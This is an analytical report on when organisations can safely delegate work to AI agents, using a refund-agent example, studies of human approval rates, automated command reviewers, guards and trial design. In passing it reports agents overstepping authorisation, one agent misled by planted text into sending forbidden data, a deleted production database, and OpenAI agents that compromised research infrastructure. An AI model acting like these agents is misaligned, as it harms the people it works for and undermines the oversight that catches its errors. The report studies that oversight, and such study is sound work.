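This way of deciding is much older than AI agents. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, described the best rule for a pattern-recognition system that can reject an input instead of classifying it. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* credits him with the version based on costs. The system rejects an input when its chance of error is above a threshold, t:

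```
t = (cost of rejecting − cost of a correct answer)
    / (cost of an error − cost of a correct answer)
```

In the shop's case, a correct answer costs −B, an error costs L and a rejection costs H − B. The threshold is then H / (B + L), so the shop's rule is the same as Chow's.

*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes of input. The shop could likewise set a separate threshold for each type of case. If the agent is overconfident about subscriptions but not about damaged parcels, subscriptions need a higher threshold.

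Research on learning to defer also considers how well the person would do. If staff succeed with probability h, the agent is the better choice when:

```
p > h − H / (B + L)
```

If staff get 95% of refunds right, the agent needs a 75% chance of success with the cap, instead of 80%. The formula also covers cases that are hard for both the agent and staff. If each has a 30% chance of getting a confused complaint right, passing it to staff costs $10 and gains nothing. Lin and colleagues call the improvement that stepping in would bring the "intervention advantage" and distinguish it from the chance that the run will fail.

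### A confidence threshold for clinical audits

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, tested this kind of threshold at Scale AI, a company that evaluates AI systems. They gave 16 agents 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each agent gave a verdict and stated its confidence. Verdicts above a threshold stood, and the rest would go to a clinician. The reliability of the whole arrangement is:

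```
share accepted × success rate of accepted cases
    + share reviewed × success rate of reviewed cases
```

The researchers chose each agent's threshold on half of the cases, aiming five points above their target to leave a margin. They then fixed the threshold and tested it on the other half.

GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of all cases and Sonnet 5 on 72.5%. To reach a target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases and 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. Choosing cases at random would have meant reviewing nearly half of them to reach the target plus its margin, so using confidence to choose them saved some work with GPT-5.4 and considerably more with Sonnet 5. At the shop's volume of 2,000 cases a day, Sonnet 5 would need 192 fewer reviews a day than GPT-5.4.

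No clinicians took part in this test, so Chatrath and colleagues assumed that reviewers would resolve 90% of the cases they received. Under that assumption, no threshold could raise overall reliability above 90%. The 90% figure may be optimistic, because the cases that agents doubt could also be harder for people. Some agents also used few distinct confidence values, which limited the choice of thresholds. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five across all its cases.

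### Where the rule breaks

The rule is a poor guide to very large losses. If the agent could delete the order database and cost the shop $100,000, it would need a success rate of about 99.99%. To be reasonably sure of that, the shop would have to run roughly 30,000 test cases without a failure. Even then, the rule treats a rare disaster like many small losses with the same average, which is wrong if the disaster would close the business. It is much easier to take away the agent's permission to delete the database.

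Chatrath and colleagues allow for this with a second condition, such as a maximum probability of a severe event. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, suggests stronger warnings or an extra confirmation for actions that would be hard to undo.

The rule also doesn't account for whether failures happen together. Suppose the agent gets all 2,000 cases right on nine days out of ten, but on the tenth a faulty software update makes it get them all wrong. Its success rate is still 90% and its average value with the cap is still $15 per case, but the shop loses $60,000 in one day. A ceiling on expected violations wouldn't help, because the expected number is the same whether or not failures happen together. Staff might not help much either. If the shop noticed the fault and sent them all 2,000 cases, a team that normally takes 400 a day would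 need five days to clear them.

Some losses have no obvious price, such as the harm from giving a customer's address to a stranger. The shop can still use the rule to find the break-even cost of a failure. An agent with a 90% success rate is worth using only if an average failure costs less than $80. Managers who can't put a figure on a privacy breach may still be able to agree that it is worse than an $80 loss.

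### How often people approve what agents ask

So far, staff have handled the doubtful cases themselves. Having the agent prepare the refund and a person approve it is cheaper, but the person may not check it closely.

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accepted 93% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the figure had reached 97% by August. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code proposed, which suggests that they examine a plan more closely than a single command.

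To test whether people notice dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers and told them only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

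Auto Mode, the model that reviews commands in place of the user, blocked 89% of the same commands. It let through six of the 143 that people caught. Requiring approval from both a person and Auto Mode would therefore have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for Auto Mode alone.

Anthropic used this study to justify making Auto Mode the default, and the test conditions may have made people look worse than they are. The testers had no code of their own at stake, so they may have been less careful than a developer protecting a live database. The testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been hastier to begin with.

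Clearly dangerous commands are probably easier for a model to catch than subtle ones. In Anthropic's earlier test on 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised, Auto Mode missed 17%. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Auto Mode also returns control to the user after three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, regardless of the agent's confidence.

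People outside software also approve actions they never asked for. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass.

Participants who had to approve or block every action blocked 59.6% of the seven that should have been escalated. In a second group, a model handled the routine actions and correctly escalated all seven to the participants, who blocked 53.9% of them and approved the rest.

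A third group wrote rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 81.4% of the rules. When the assistant asked about one of the seven actions, they approved it 66.8% of the time. Overall they blocked only about 40%, although they saw fewer prompts than people who approved everything. So reducing the number of prompts doesn't by itself make people more careful.

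Some of these approvals were probably not mistakes. In the first group, 88% of participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, and many may have been glad of the help. The 35% who let it read private messages are harder to explain.

### What reviewers miss

People can approve a harmful action because the prompt leaves out what they need to know. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that is allowed to send an auditor only the summary totals from some invoices. Planted text misleads the agent into asking to send a file with the full invoice rows. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so the request looks fine.

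Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four displays:

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
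| The same facts, with the action's overall effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

More information clearly helped. Stating the overall effect may have helped further, but with 20 people per display, the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. Stating the effect made no difference when the harm depended on several steps in sequence, where people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with either of those two displays.

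Better displays take longer to review. If every one of the shop's 2,000 daily cases needed approval, reviewing them with the last display would take about 18 hours of staff time a day, twice as much as with the short description. Reviewers who used it also refused more legitimate requests. Half of the requests they saw were unsafe, so they expected trouble more often than the shop's staff would. Hossain and colleagues warn that habit could become the main risk when violations are rare.

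Reviewers can miss errors even when they have expertise and make an effort. According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), 36 people who oversaw a coding agent were confident while missing hidden defects, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of a specific fault. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a study in which 203 peer reviewers found about a third of the ten major errors in a scientific paper.

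Other people stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents causing problems with files. In 80 of them, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the approval prompt showed a command but not its effects. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain any code.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that most experiments on oversight use artificial tasks, so none of these rates will carry over exactly to a refund desk. Even so, the rates make it unsafe to assume that a person who approves an action has checked it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also warns that people who mostly approve the output of fast systems can lose the knowledge they need to judge it.

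### What an approval step is worth

The shop can work out the value of an approval step in the same way as the value of delegation. Suppose the agent fails on 10% of cases and staff take over any failure that the reviewer catches. Each caught failure turns a loss of L into a gain of $10:

```
value per case = 0.1 × share of failures caught × (L + 10)
```

| Share of failures caught | Value without the cap | Value with the cap |
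|---|---|---|
| 5%, like Anthropic's testers after 50 prompts | $0.95 | $0.20 |
| 13.6%, like Anthropic's testers overall | $2.58 | $0.54 |
| 75.8%, like reviewers with the best display | $14.40 | $3.03 |

These figures leave out the reviewer's time and the correct refunds that a reviewer wrongly refuses. At the refusal rate for the best display, the wrong refusals alone would cost about $1.28 per case. With the cap, that leaves about $1.75 per case to pay for the reviewer's time. A tired reviewer adds almost nothing once the cap is in place, so the shop would do better to require approval only for the few actions that no cap can make safe.

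On long tasks, when the user checks the work also matters. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, built a model that schedules checks to minimise the expected time spent confirming steps, finding and correcting errors, and redoing the work that followed them. In a test with 48 people, checks during the task cut completion time by 13.54% compared with a single check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred them.

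Hossain and colleagues propose that software block clear violations and send people the cases where it lacks evidence, stating what is missing. In their tests with one agent, blocking alone, without human review, cut the share of attacks that caused harm from 43.3% to 5.0%. For the shop, this would mean asking staff whether a customer's bank has already reversed a charge, instead of showing them another $45 refund to approve.

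## Do limits and calibration lead organisations to delegate more?

Once the $50 cap is in place, the shop gains little from approving each of its agent's refunds, so it has a good reason to let the agent work alone. There is much less evidence about whether companies act on such reasons than about how well guards and confidence scores work.

### How limits could help a company start

Michael Gerstenhaber, a vice-president at Google Cloud, argues for limits in an interview, *How leaders can scale AI by trading control for trust (Q&A)* (Morange and Gerstenhaber, 2026). He says models can already do the work, but companies don't feel safe putting them into production. He advises companies to give an agent a low-risk task, audit the results and widen its scope as their confidence grows. Google sells a platform for this, and he offers no data, but his reasoning makes sense for a company that mainly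 fears a large loss.

If the shop tries its agent on 100 refund cases a day and the agent fails on ten, those failures would cost $1,800 a day without the cap and $300 with it, at the average losses assumed earlier. A manager who would reject the trial without the cap might accept it with the cap.

The shop could then extend the agent's authority in stages, based on its record. If the agent handles 3,000 cases without a violation, the shop can be about 95% sure that the violation rate on similar cases is below one in 1,000. But a record of $40 refunds is weak evidence about $90 refunds, which may involve different products and more determined fraud. The record also overstates the agent's compliance, because the guard blocks any refund above the $50 cap. Before raising the cap, the shop should count how often the agent tried to exceed it.

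Records also go out of date. Bernard (2026), in *Agentic AI A New Frontier for Corporate Governance*, warns company directors that a supplier's update can change how an agent interprets instructions even if nobody at the company has changed the agent. Holmström (2026) recommends that organisations monitor the authority they have delegated and periodically renegotiate it. Under this approach, an agent could lose authority as well as gain it.

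*Reinterpreting agency theory in the era of artificial intelligence* adds the ability to recover from failures. Its theory is that people will keep relying on agents if the terms of the task are clear, they can see how the agent is governed, and someone can correct mistakes. This seems plausible for the shop, which can cancel a mistaken store credit more easily than it can recover cash, but it is a prediction, not a measurement, of how people behave.

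### Accurate confidence can reduce delegation

Confidence scores could help a company delegate more by showing its few reviewers which cases to check. In *How agents can delegate better*, Tomasev and Yadav (2026) also suggest saving people's time by breaking a job into parts until each is simple enough to verify, and using human experts for the parts that require judgement.

But better calibration can also lead organisations to delegate less. Rabanser and colleagues point out that poor calibration can lead people either to trust an agent too much or to take over needlessly. If the shop's agent states 90% confidence on 1,000 cases but succeeds on only 60% of them, all 1,000 would go back to staff once its confidence scores were corrected.

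Most agents in published tests have been overconfident, so a company that takes their confidence at face value will probably delegate less at first once they are calibrated. A company that reviews everything will probably delegate more, because it could use accurate confidence scores to find cases that no longer need a reviewer, provided the agent can tell its likely successes from its likely failures.

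### Capability, workflow and cost

Gerstenhaber's view that models are already good enough is open to dispute. At Claude Opus 5's 66.5% success rate in Thinkingbox, the shop's agent would be worth using only if an average failure cost less than about $10, but under the cap it costs $30. Tighter limits can make up for some lack of capability, but a cap low enough to bring the average below $10 would probably exclude many ordinary refunds.

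OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's researchers intervened at least once in over half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The figure covers the six months before the report. An intervention doesn't prove that the agent would otherwise have failed, since a researcher may step in just to save time.

OpenAI has increased its use of agents despite frequent interventions. Before June 2026, agents in its research organisation ran for less total time than staff worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. If a researcher notices what needs correcting, she can spend ten minutes correcting an agent on a six-hour job and still save most of the day.

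The consultancy McKinsey surveyed 1,719 people in May and June 2026 for *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026). Of respondents from companies with revenues above $1 billion, 40% said they were scaling agents in at least one part of the business, up from 27% a year earlier. The share at smaller companies stayed at 22%. Across companies of all sizes, 37% of respondents said AI had contributed to earnings, about the same as the year before.

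Agents may increase profits despite these figures, because the earnings question covered every kind of AI, including chatbots, and benefits may take more than a year to appear in the accounts. "Scaling" is also a poor measure of delegation in the sense used here, because a company can use agents widely and still have staff check everything they do.

Tara Balakrishnan, who worked on the survey, argues that the main constraint is increasingly an organisation's ability to absorb change. Some of the results support her. Nearly three-quarters of "high performers", the respondents who attributed at least 5% of earnings to AI and called its value significant, said their organisations had fundamentally redesigned workflows around it, compared with a quarter of the others. Smaller companies can buy many of the same models and guards as large ones, so their lack of growth also suggests that something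 other than access to these tools is holding them back.

Gerstenhaber and Balakrishnan may disagree less than they seem to. When the shop decides which refunds its agent can pay and which cases go to staff, it both sets limits and redesigns a workflow.

One in five respondents said operating costs had also restricted their organisation's use of AI. High performers reported cost limits on coding agents about three times as often as others. For these companies, a cheaper model might increase delegation more than a better guard would.

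### Premature trust and complacent supervisors

Good test results can also lead a company to delegate too soon. Rabanser and colleagues cite Replit's deleted database and a New York City government chatbot that gave businesses illegal advice. They write that such systems had appeared capable in internal assessments before they failed in use. Broader tests of reliability would help. Starting small would also help, provided that someone notices the errors, because customers have little reason to report those that benefit them, such as too large a refund.

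Bernard worries that staff will stop checking agents that seem confident and competent. Limits could make this worse if people assume that the software will catch anything serious. In Yan's experiment, people who wrote permission rules in advance blocked fewer of the actions that went beyond the task than people who reviewed every action. This fits Bernard's worry, though allowing some of those actions was probably not a mistake.

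Data from Claude Code give a partial answer. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with about 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, with interruptions rising from 5% to around 9% of turns (a turn is one stretch of the agent's work). Anthropic concludes that as users gain experience, they move from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

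That may be true of many users, but a higher interruption rate could also mean they take on harder tasks. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections, which doesn't show whether they would notice a dangerous command. The most experienced users may also have been unusually willing to delegate from the start. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study appeared in February must have averaged about five a day.

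People outside Claude Code also seem to supervise complex work less closely. When other companies' software used Anthropic's models, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks showed some human involvement, compared with 67% on complex ones. One likely reason is that approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. If so, people may delegate long tasks because checking them is too much work, without evidence that the agent is reliable.

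### Where the work goes

If an agent does more of the work, someone or something still has to check it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines this at a software company with several hundred engineers. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling the number of pull requests each engineer completed. A pull request is a proposed change to code, which colleagues normally review before it goes into the product. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

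The company reached its target in the tenth month, by which time AI had written about 90% of pull requests. Reviewing changed at least as much as writing:

| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share that an AI tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |
| Share that a person reviewed with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |

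The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. People reviewed more than twice as many changes as before, but the number that no person reviewed grew about ninefold. Much of the additional human review consisted of approvals without comment. The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled.

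This is close to a staged handover with error rates measured before and after. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But these measures don't capture hidden defects, outages or code that becomes harder to maintain. A team that reviews less may also find fewer of the mistakes it needs to undo.

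The company handed over review because its reviewers couldn't keep up, not because a confidence score had identified safe changes. A productivity target and a shortage of reviewers seem to have been enough to make it delegate, which is a serious problem for the idea that organisations delegate when they have good evidence.

Some companies deliberately remove human review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes an instruction that StrongDM, a software company, gives its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." Reviewers may also skim or skip reviews because the rising volume tires them, according to the same study. StrongDM's rule at least makes the delegation explicit, whereas records of a tired reviewer's approval can suggest that someone checked the code properly.

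### Did the controls cause the growth?

To test whether limits and calibration lead to delegation, a study would have to measure all three. The main sources each cover only part of this:

| Source | Limits | Calibration | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Whether agents appear to have safeguards | Only a hint, from how often the agent asks questions | Automatic approval, interruptions and length of turns |
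| Tinkoff and colleagues | Whether companies work to prevent unauthorised actions | Not measured | Companies scaling agents, with or without review |
| OpenAI | Computing use before and after new restrictions | Not measured | Agents' running time and human interventions |
| He and colleagues | Not measured | Not measured | AI-written changes and changes without human review |
| Rabanser and colleagues | Compliance with rules in tests | Measured directly | Not measured |

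Anthropic found that 80% of the tool calls from other companies' software came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or human approval. A model made these classifications and often overestimated human involvement. More importantly, the figure doesn't show whether companies deployed the agents because of the safeguards. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, which hints at calibration, but Anthropic cautions that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments.

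Even if use and controls rise together, the controls may not be the cause, because models have been improving at the same time. Suppose the shop introduces its cap in March, its supplier releases a better model in April, and by June the agent handles twice as many cases alone. The growth could come from the cap, the new model or both. At Anthropic, staff's average number of interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic released two major models in those months, so the staff may have intervened less because the agent made fewer mistakes.

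Delegating more can also lead organisations to add controls. In McKinsey's survey, high performers were more likely than others both to scale agents and to work on preventing unauthorised actions. Their controls may have let them expand, but a company with hundreds of agents also has more reason to invest in controls than a company with two. There were only 92 high performers, and a single survey can't show whether the controls or the expansion came first.

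Even with monthly data on individual developers, He and colleagues couldn't separate the effect of better models from that of growing use. They checked their method by pretending that a new model had come out in August 2025. The imaginary release appeared to raise output as much as the real ones did, so the method was picking up a general upward trend. A company that compared delegation before and after it installed a guard could likewise mistake a general upward trend for the guard's effect.

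Anthropic offers one argument that capability isn't the whole explanation. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th-percentile length of a Claude Code turn rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. It rose smoothly, without jumps when new models came out. Anthropic suggests that users' trust was growing and that existing models could handle more autonomy than people gave them. But a smooth rise would also occur if developers adopted new models gradually. Adoption may take months, as He and colleagues think it did at their company. These long turns are also unusual, since the median turn lasted about 45 seconds.

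### When companies change an agent's authority

Anthropic's decision on Claude Code fits the claim more closely. The company made Auto Mode the default after finding that this guard caught far more dangerous commands than human testers did. A measured control led to more delegation, at least in the product's default settings. But the decision depended on how well the guard caught dangerous commands, not on whether the coding agent could predict its own failures.

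OpenAI reduced its agents' authority in response to their behaviour in July 2026. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it temporarily shut down a service used for training models, then restored it with significant additional restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and some other work resumed under stronger controls. OpenAI evidently treated better controls as a condition for continuing, which supports part of the claim, but its report doesn't give error rates before and after the change.

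On 7 August, OpenAI introduced a further restriction, requiring researchers to run its Astra model in more secure environments because it had preliminary evidence that the model might have critical cyber capabilities. In the following week, the computing power assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the amount assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the reduction.

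These figures measure training and experiments, not the ordinary tasks staff delegate to agents, but they suggest that limiting one model can shift work to another without reducing the total much. The same could happen at the shop if it restricted its refund agent but left another team's agent with looser rules.

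## Which experiments would test these claims?

Company records can't separate the effects of limits and calibration from those of better models, but an experiment could if it assigned the limits and confidence scores at random. It would also need predictions specific enough to fail:

| Prediction | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Enforcing rules lowers violations without an equal loss of completed work | Violations fall by less than half, or guards cost at least as many properly completed cases as they prevent violations |
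| Confidence scores improve the choice of cases to review | With the same number of reviews, staff correct no more of the agent's failures than if software picked the cases at random |
| Guards and calibrated scores together raise the share of work that managers safely delegate | Managers with both leave no more cases unreviewed than managers with neither, or do so only by accepting larger losses |

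The company has to set these standards before the trial, or it could call almost any result a success. The first is strict enough to fail a guard that prevents ten violations per 1,000 cases but blocks 14 proper refunds, even though staff can still pay a blocked refund and a violation may cost far more than the delay. The trial should therefore report results in dollars as well.

The tests of ToolGuard and Skilder covered part of the first prediction in simulations. *AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that had the policy only in their prompt with agents that also had a trained guard. The guard cut the success rate of attacks by 40% to 44% and led to fewer rejections of harmless requests. This reduction in attacks is slightly short of the 50% standard in the table, but a shop's result could be better or worse because it mostly serves ordinary customers.

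### The closest field trials

In August 2024, Alibaba randomly assigned 647 customer service workers on its Taobao site either to handle every chat themselves or to supervise an agent on some of the routine ones. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) analyses 680,676 chats from that month, of which only 5.8% were routine enough for the agent. In those chats, access to the agent cut the average duration by 16.8% but lowered customer ratings by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. Customers were about as likely to come back with the same problem within a week whether or not the worker had access to the agent.

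Results depended on how a person became involved. The table compares the agent's 11,069 chats with similar ones that workers handled without it.

| What happened | Share of chats | Duration | Rating | Repeat contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent finished alone | 35.0% | −64.6% | −0.86 | No clear change |
| Software detected a problem beyond the agent's ability | 44.1% | +19.1% | No clear change | No clear change |
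| Software detected a frustrated customer | 8.6% | +40.8% | −0.93 | +6 points |
| The worker stepped in first | 12.3% | +9.5% | −0.52 | −3.2 points (weak evidence) |

Chats with frustrated customers reached staff late, and staff then put less effort into them. This supports the idea that a warning has to arrive early, although Alibaba did not assign these four groups at random. The trial also shows that one measure of success isn't enough, because the same agent did well on speed and badly on ratings.

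Alibaba's trial varied whether workers had an agent, but not the agent's limits or any display of its confidence. In a Microsoft trial with a similar aim, *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent*, Bono, Cheng and Lozano (2025) gave some of 162 administrators an agent for managing access rules. Accuracy rose by 48%, and tasks took 43% less time at the same accuracy. *Selling in the Wild* (2026) randomised visitors to 100 websites over 153 days, comparing models while holding the guardrails constant. A test of guardrails would need to vary them and keep the model fixed.

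Medicine has a better precedent for using a score to reduce review. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomised 105,934 women. Two radiologists read every mammogram in one group, while an AI risk score determined whether one or two did in the other. The researchers counted the cancers that screening had missed and that appeared within two years or before the next screening, and found 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that using the score reduced reading work by 44.2%.

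The researchers had decided in advance to accept no more than a 20% increase in missed cancers. The data were compatible with anything from a 35% decrease to an 18% increase, so the result only just met that standard. The range was wide, even with over 100,000 women, because missed cancers are rare. Lund University notes that the AI also marked suspicious areas on the images, so the trial doesn't isolate the effect of using the score to assign readers.

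### Do people use confidence scores well?

Experiments suggest that an AI's confidence score is more useful for routing cases than as a number for people to read. In the first stage of the closest study, *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026), people judged whether statements were true while seeing a calibrated probability from GPT-4o. They were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the 73.3% they would have achieved by copying the AI. When the AI was confident, people did worse than the AI because they gave its estimate too little weight, mainly out of overconfidence in their own information.

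The researchers preregistered the second stage in *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration* (2024). The plan called for 2,000 participants, each judging eight statements under each of five arrangements. In four of these, participants either saw the AI's probability or didn't, and software either decided the cases where the AI was confident or left every case to people. The fifth replaced the exact probability with one of three levels.

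When people decided every case, seeing the probability improved their accuracy, and the three-level signal worked about as well. When software decided the confident cases, showing the probability on the rest added almost nothing. All the probabilities people saw were calibrated, so the study can't show whether recalibration helps.

Other experiments found that people make limited use of AI advice. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered 37.0% of questions correctly alone and 49.8% after seeing the AI's answers, although the researchers had told them that the AI was right about 76% of the time. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average. In *Are You Really Sure?* (2024), showing people the AI's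 confidence made them less likely to follow the AI when it was wrong but more likely to reject it when it was right, and did not directly improve their results.

### A trial of the refund agent

The shop's trial could have two stages. The first would test the agent, guards and scores under a fixed amount of review, and the second would let managers choose how much to review.

Before the first stage, the shop would use past cases to fix errors in the guards and fit the recalibration. It would then freeze the model, prompt, policy and tools. Each customer would enter one of six groups at random and stay there:

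| | No score | Raw score | Recalibrated score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules as instructions only | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
| Same instructions, plus guards | Group 4 | Group 5 | Group 6 |

In groups 4 to 6, the guards would enforce the $50 cap, the identity check and a block on orders with a known bank reversal. In groups 1 to 3, they would only record what they would have blocked. A $500 ceiling in the payment service would protect the shop in every group, so the trial couldn't measure what happens without any limit.

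The agent would state its confidence after proposing a resolution but before any money moved. Staff would then review 20% of cases in every group. Software would choose the cases with the lowest scores, or choose at random in groups without scores. Reviewers could see a label and a rounded figure, such as "low (65%)", the format used in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025).

Recalibration keeps the scores in the same order, so groups 2 and 3 would send the same kinds of case to staff. Any difference in how well their reviewers work would therefore come from the number on the screen. A difference between groups 1 and 2 could come from either the choice of cases or the display.

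| Outcome | How to count it |
|---|---|
| Unreviewed cases | Share of cases that finish without a person checking them |
| Violations | Actions that ran and broke a rule, with blocked attempts counted separately |
| Losses | Money paid in error, plus the cost of putting mistakes right |
| Completed work | Cases with the right result and no violation |
| Over-blocking | Permitted requests that a guard blocked or the agent refused |
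| Staff hours | Time spent on reviews, takeovers and blocked cases |

Independent graders would check a random sample of cases from each group, including unreviewed ones. They would also grade the agent's original proposal, so that a reviewer's correction didn't hide the agent's failure.

To get some of these results, the shop would have to run the agent with the guard in place, because a guard changes what the agent does next. Chatrath and colleagues explain that replaying saved runs is enough when a person only accepts or rejects a finished result.

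### Managers' choices

The first stage can't show whether anyone would delegate more, because it fixes the share of unreviewed cases at 80%. The agent could become safer while its manager kept reviewing everything. A manager could also delegate more without good evidence. For example, Alibaba gave its agent to all workers the day after its trial ended, before it could have had complete figures for repeat contacts, which take seven days to collect.

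The second stage would randomly assign managers from many teams or companies to one of the six arrangements. Before each week's cases arrive, the managers would decide which types of case the agent could finish alone and up to what amount. Those with scores would also choose the confidence level below which staff review a case. An early experiment, *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (2020), included a similar condition in which people had to delegate without seeing the AI's answer.

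The main result would be the share of cases left unreviewed, provided that losses stayed below a limit fixed in advance, such as $3 per case. Without that limit, a manager could get the best result by carelessly skipping reviews.

Managers who try many thresholds can also pick one that looked safe only by luck. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) gives a selection procedure that corrects for the number of options tested, then keeps the chosen rule fixed during use. The trial could offer managers only thresholds that had passed such a test, but it would then measure a narrower range of choices.

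### How many cases?

If an agent's true violation rate is p, the chance of n independent runs without a violation is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

```
95% upper bound ≈ 3 / n
3 / 3,000 = 0.1%
```

The shop therefore needs about 3,000 clean runs to show that the rate is below 0.1%. If one run has a violation, it needs about 4,700 runs in total. Even an agent with a true rate of 0.05% would have only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 runs without a violation, so the shop should plan for more. The 60 clean runs in one of Skilder's tests give an upper bound of 5% on the rate.

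Comparing two violation rates takes more cases. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level:

```
cases per group = 7.84 × [p1 × (1 − p1) + p2 × (1 − p2)] / (p1 − p2)²
```

Distinguishing a 1% rate from a 2% rate takes about 2,300 cases per group, while distinguishing 0.1% from 0.2% takes about 23,500. The same formula gives the sample size for testing the second prediction. If random review corrects 15% of the agent's failures and score-guided review corrects 25%, the trial needs about 250 failures per group. At a 10% failure rate, that means 2,500 cases for each type of score.

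Each case can count towards both comparisons. With 1,250 graded cases in each of the six groups, the trial would have 7,500 cases in total. Half of them (3,750) would have guards, and each type of score would have 2,500.

Checking calibration needs enough cases at each level of confidence. For a bin of 100 cases, the standard error of the success rate is:

```
√(p × (1 − p) / 100)
```

With 100 cases, the standard error of the measured success rate is 5 percentage points when half the cases succeed and 4 points when 80% do. At 80%, the 95% interval runs from about 72% to 88%, which is too wide to tell whether those cases meet the shop's 80% threshold for delegation. Halving the standard error takes 400 cases.

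For the second stage, the number of managers matters more than the number of cases. If the share of unreviewed cases typically varies by 20 points between managers, detecting a 15-point difference between two arrangements takes about 28 managers in each, or 168 across all six arrangements. The 20-point figure is a guess, so a pilot should measure it. Few companies have that many managers in comparable jobs, so the experiment would probably need several companies.

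All these numbers assume independent cases. When the same customers or tasks recur, they have to be multiplied by:

```
1 + (m − 1) × r
```

Here m is the number of cases per customer or task, and r is the correlation between the results of those cases. If customers average three cases with a correlation of 0.2, the factor is 1.4 and the number of cases required rises from 7,500 to 10,500. The shop would receive that many within a week, but grading them at ten minutes each would take 1,750 hours.

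Repeated tests of the same task can add much less evidence than they seem to. Suppose a company runs 150 tasks 20 times each and finds no violations. If results never differ between attempts at the same task, as with agent A, the 3,000 runs provide only as much evidence as 150, and the upper bound on the violation rate is 2% instead of 0.1%. Kang and colleagues ran each of 50 airline tasks four times, which is useful for comparing guards but far too few runs to establish a rate of 0.1%.

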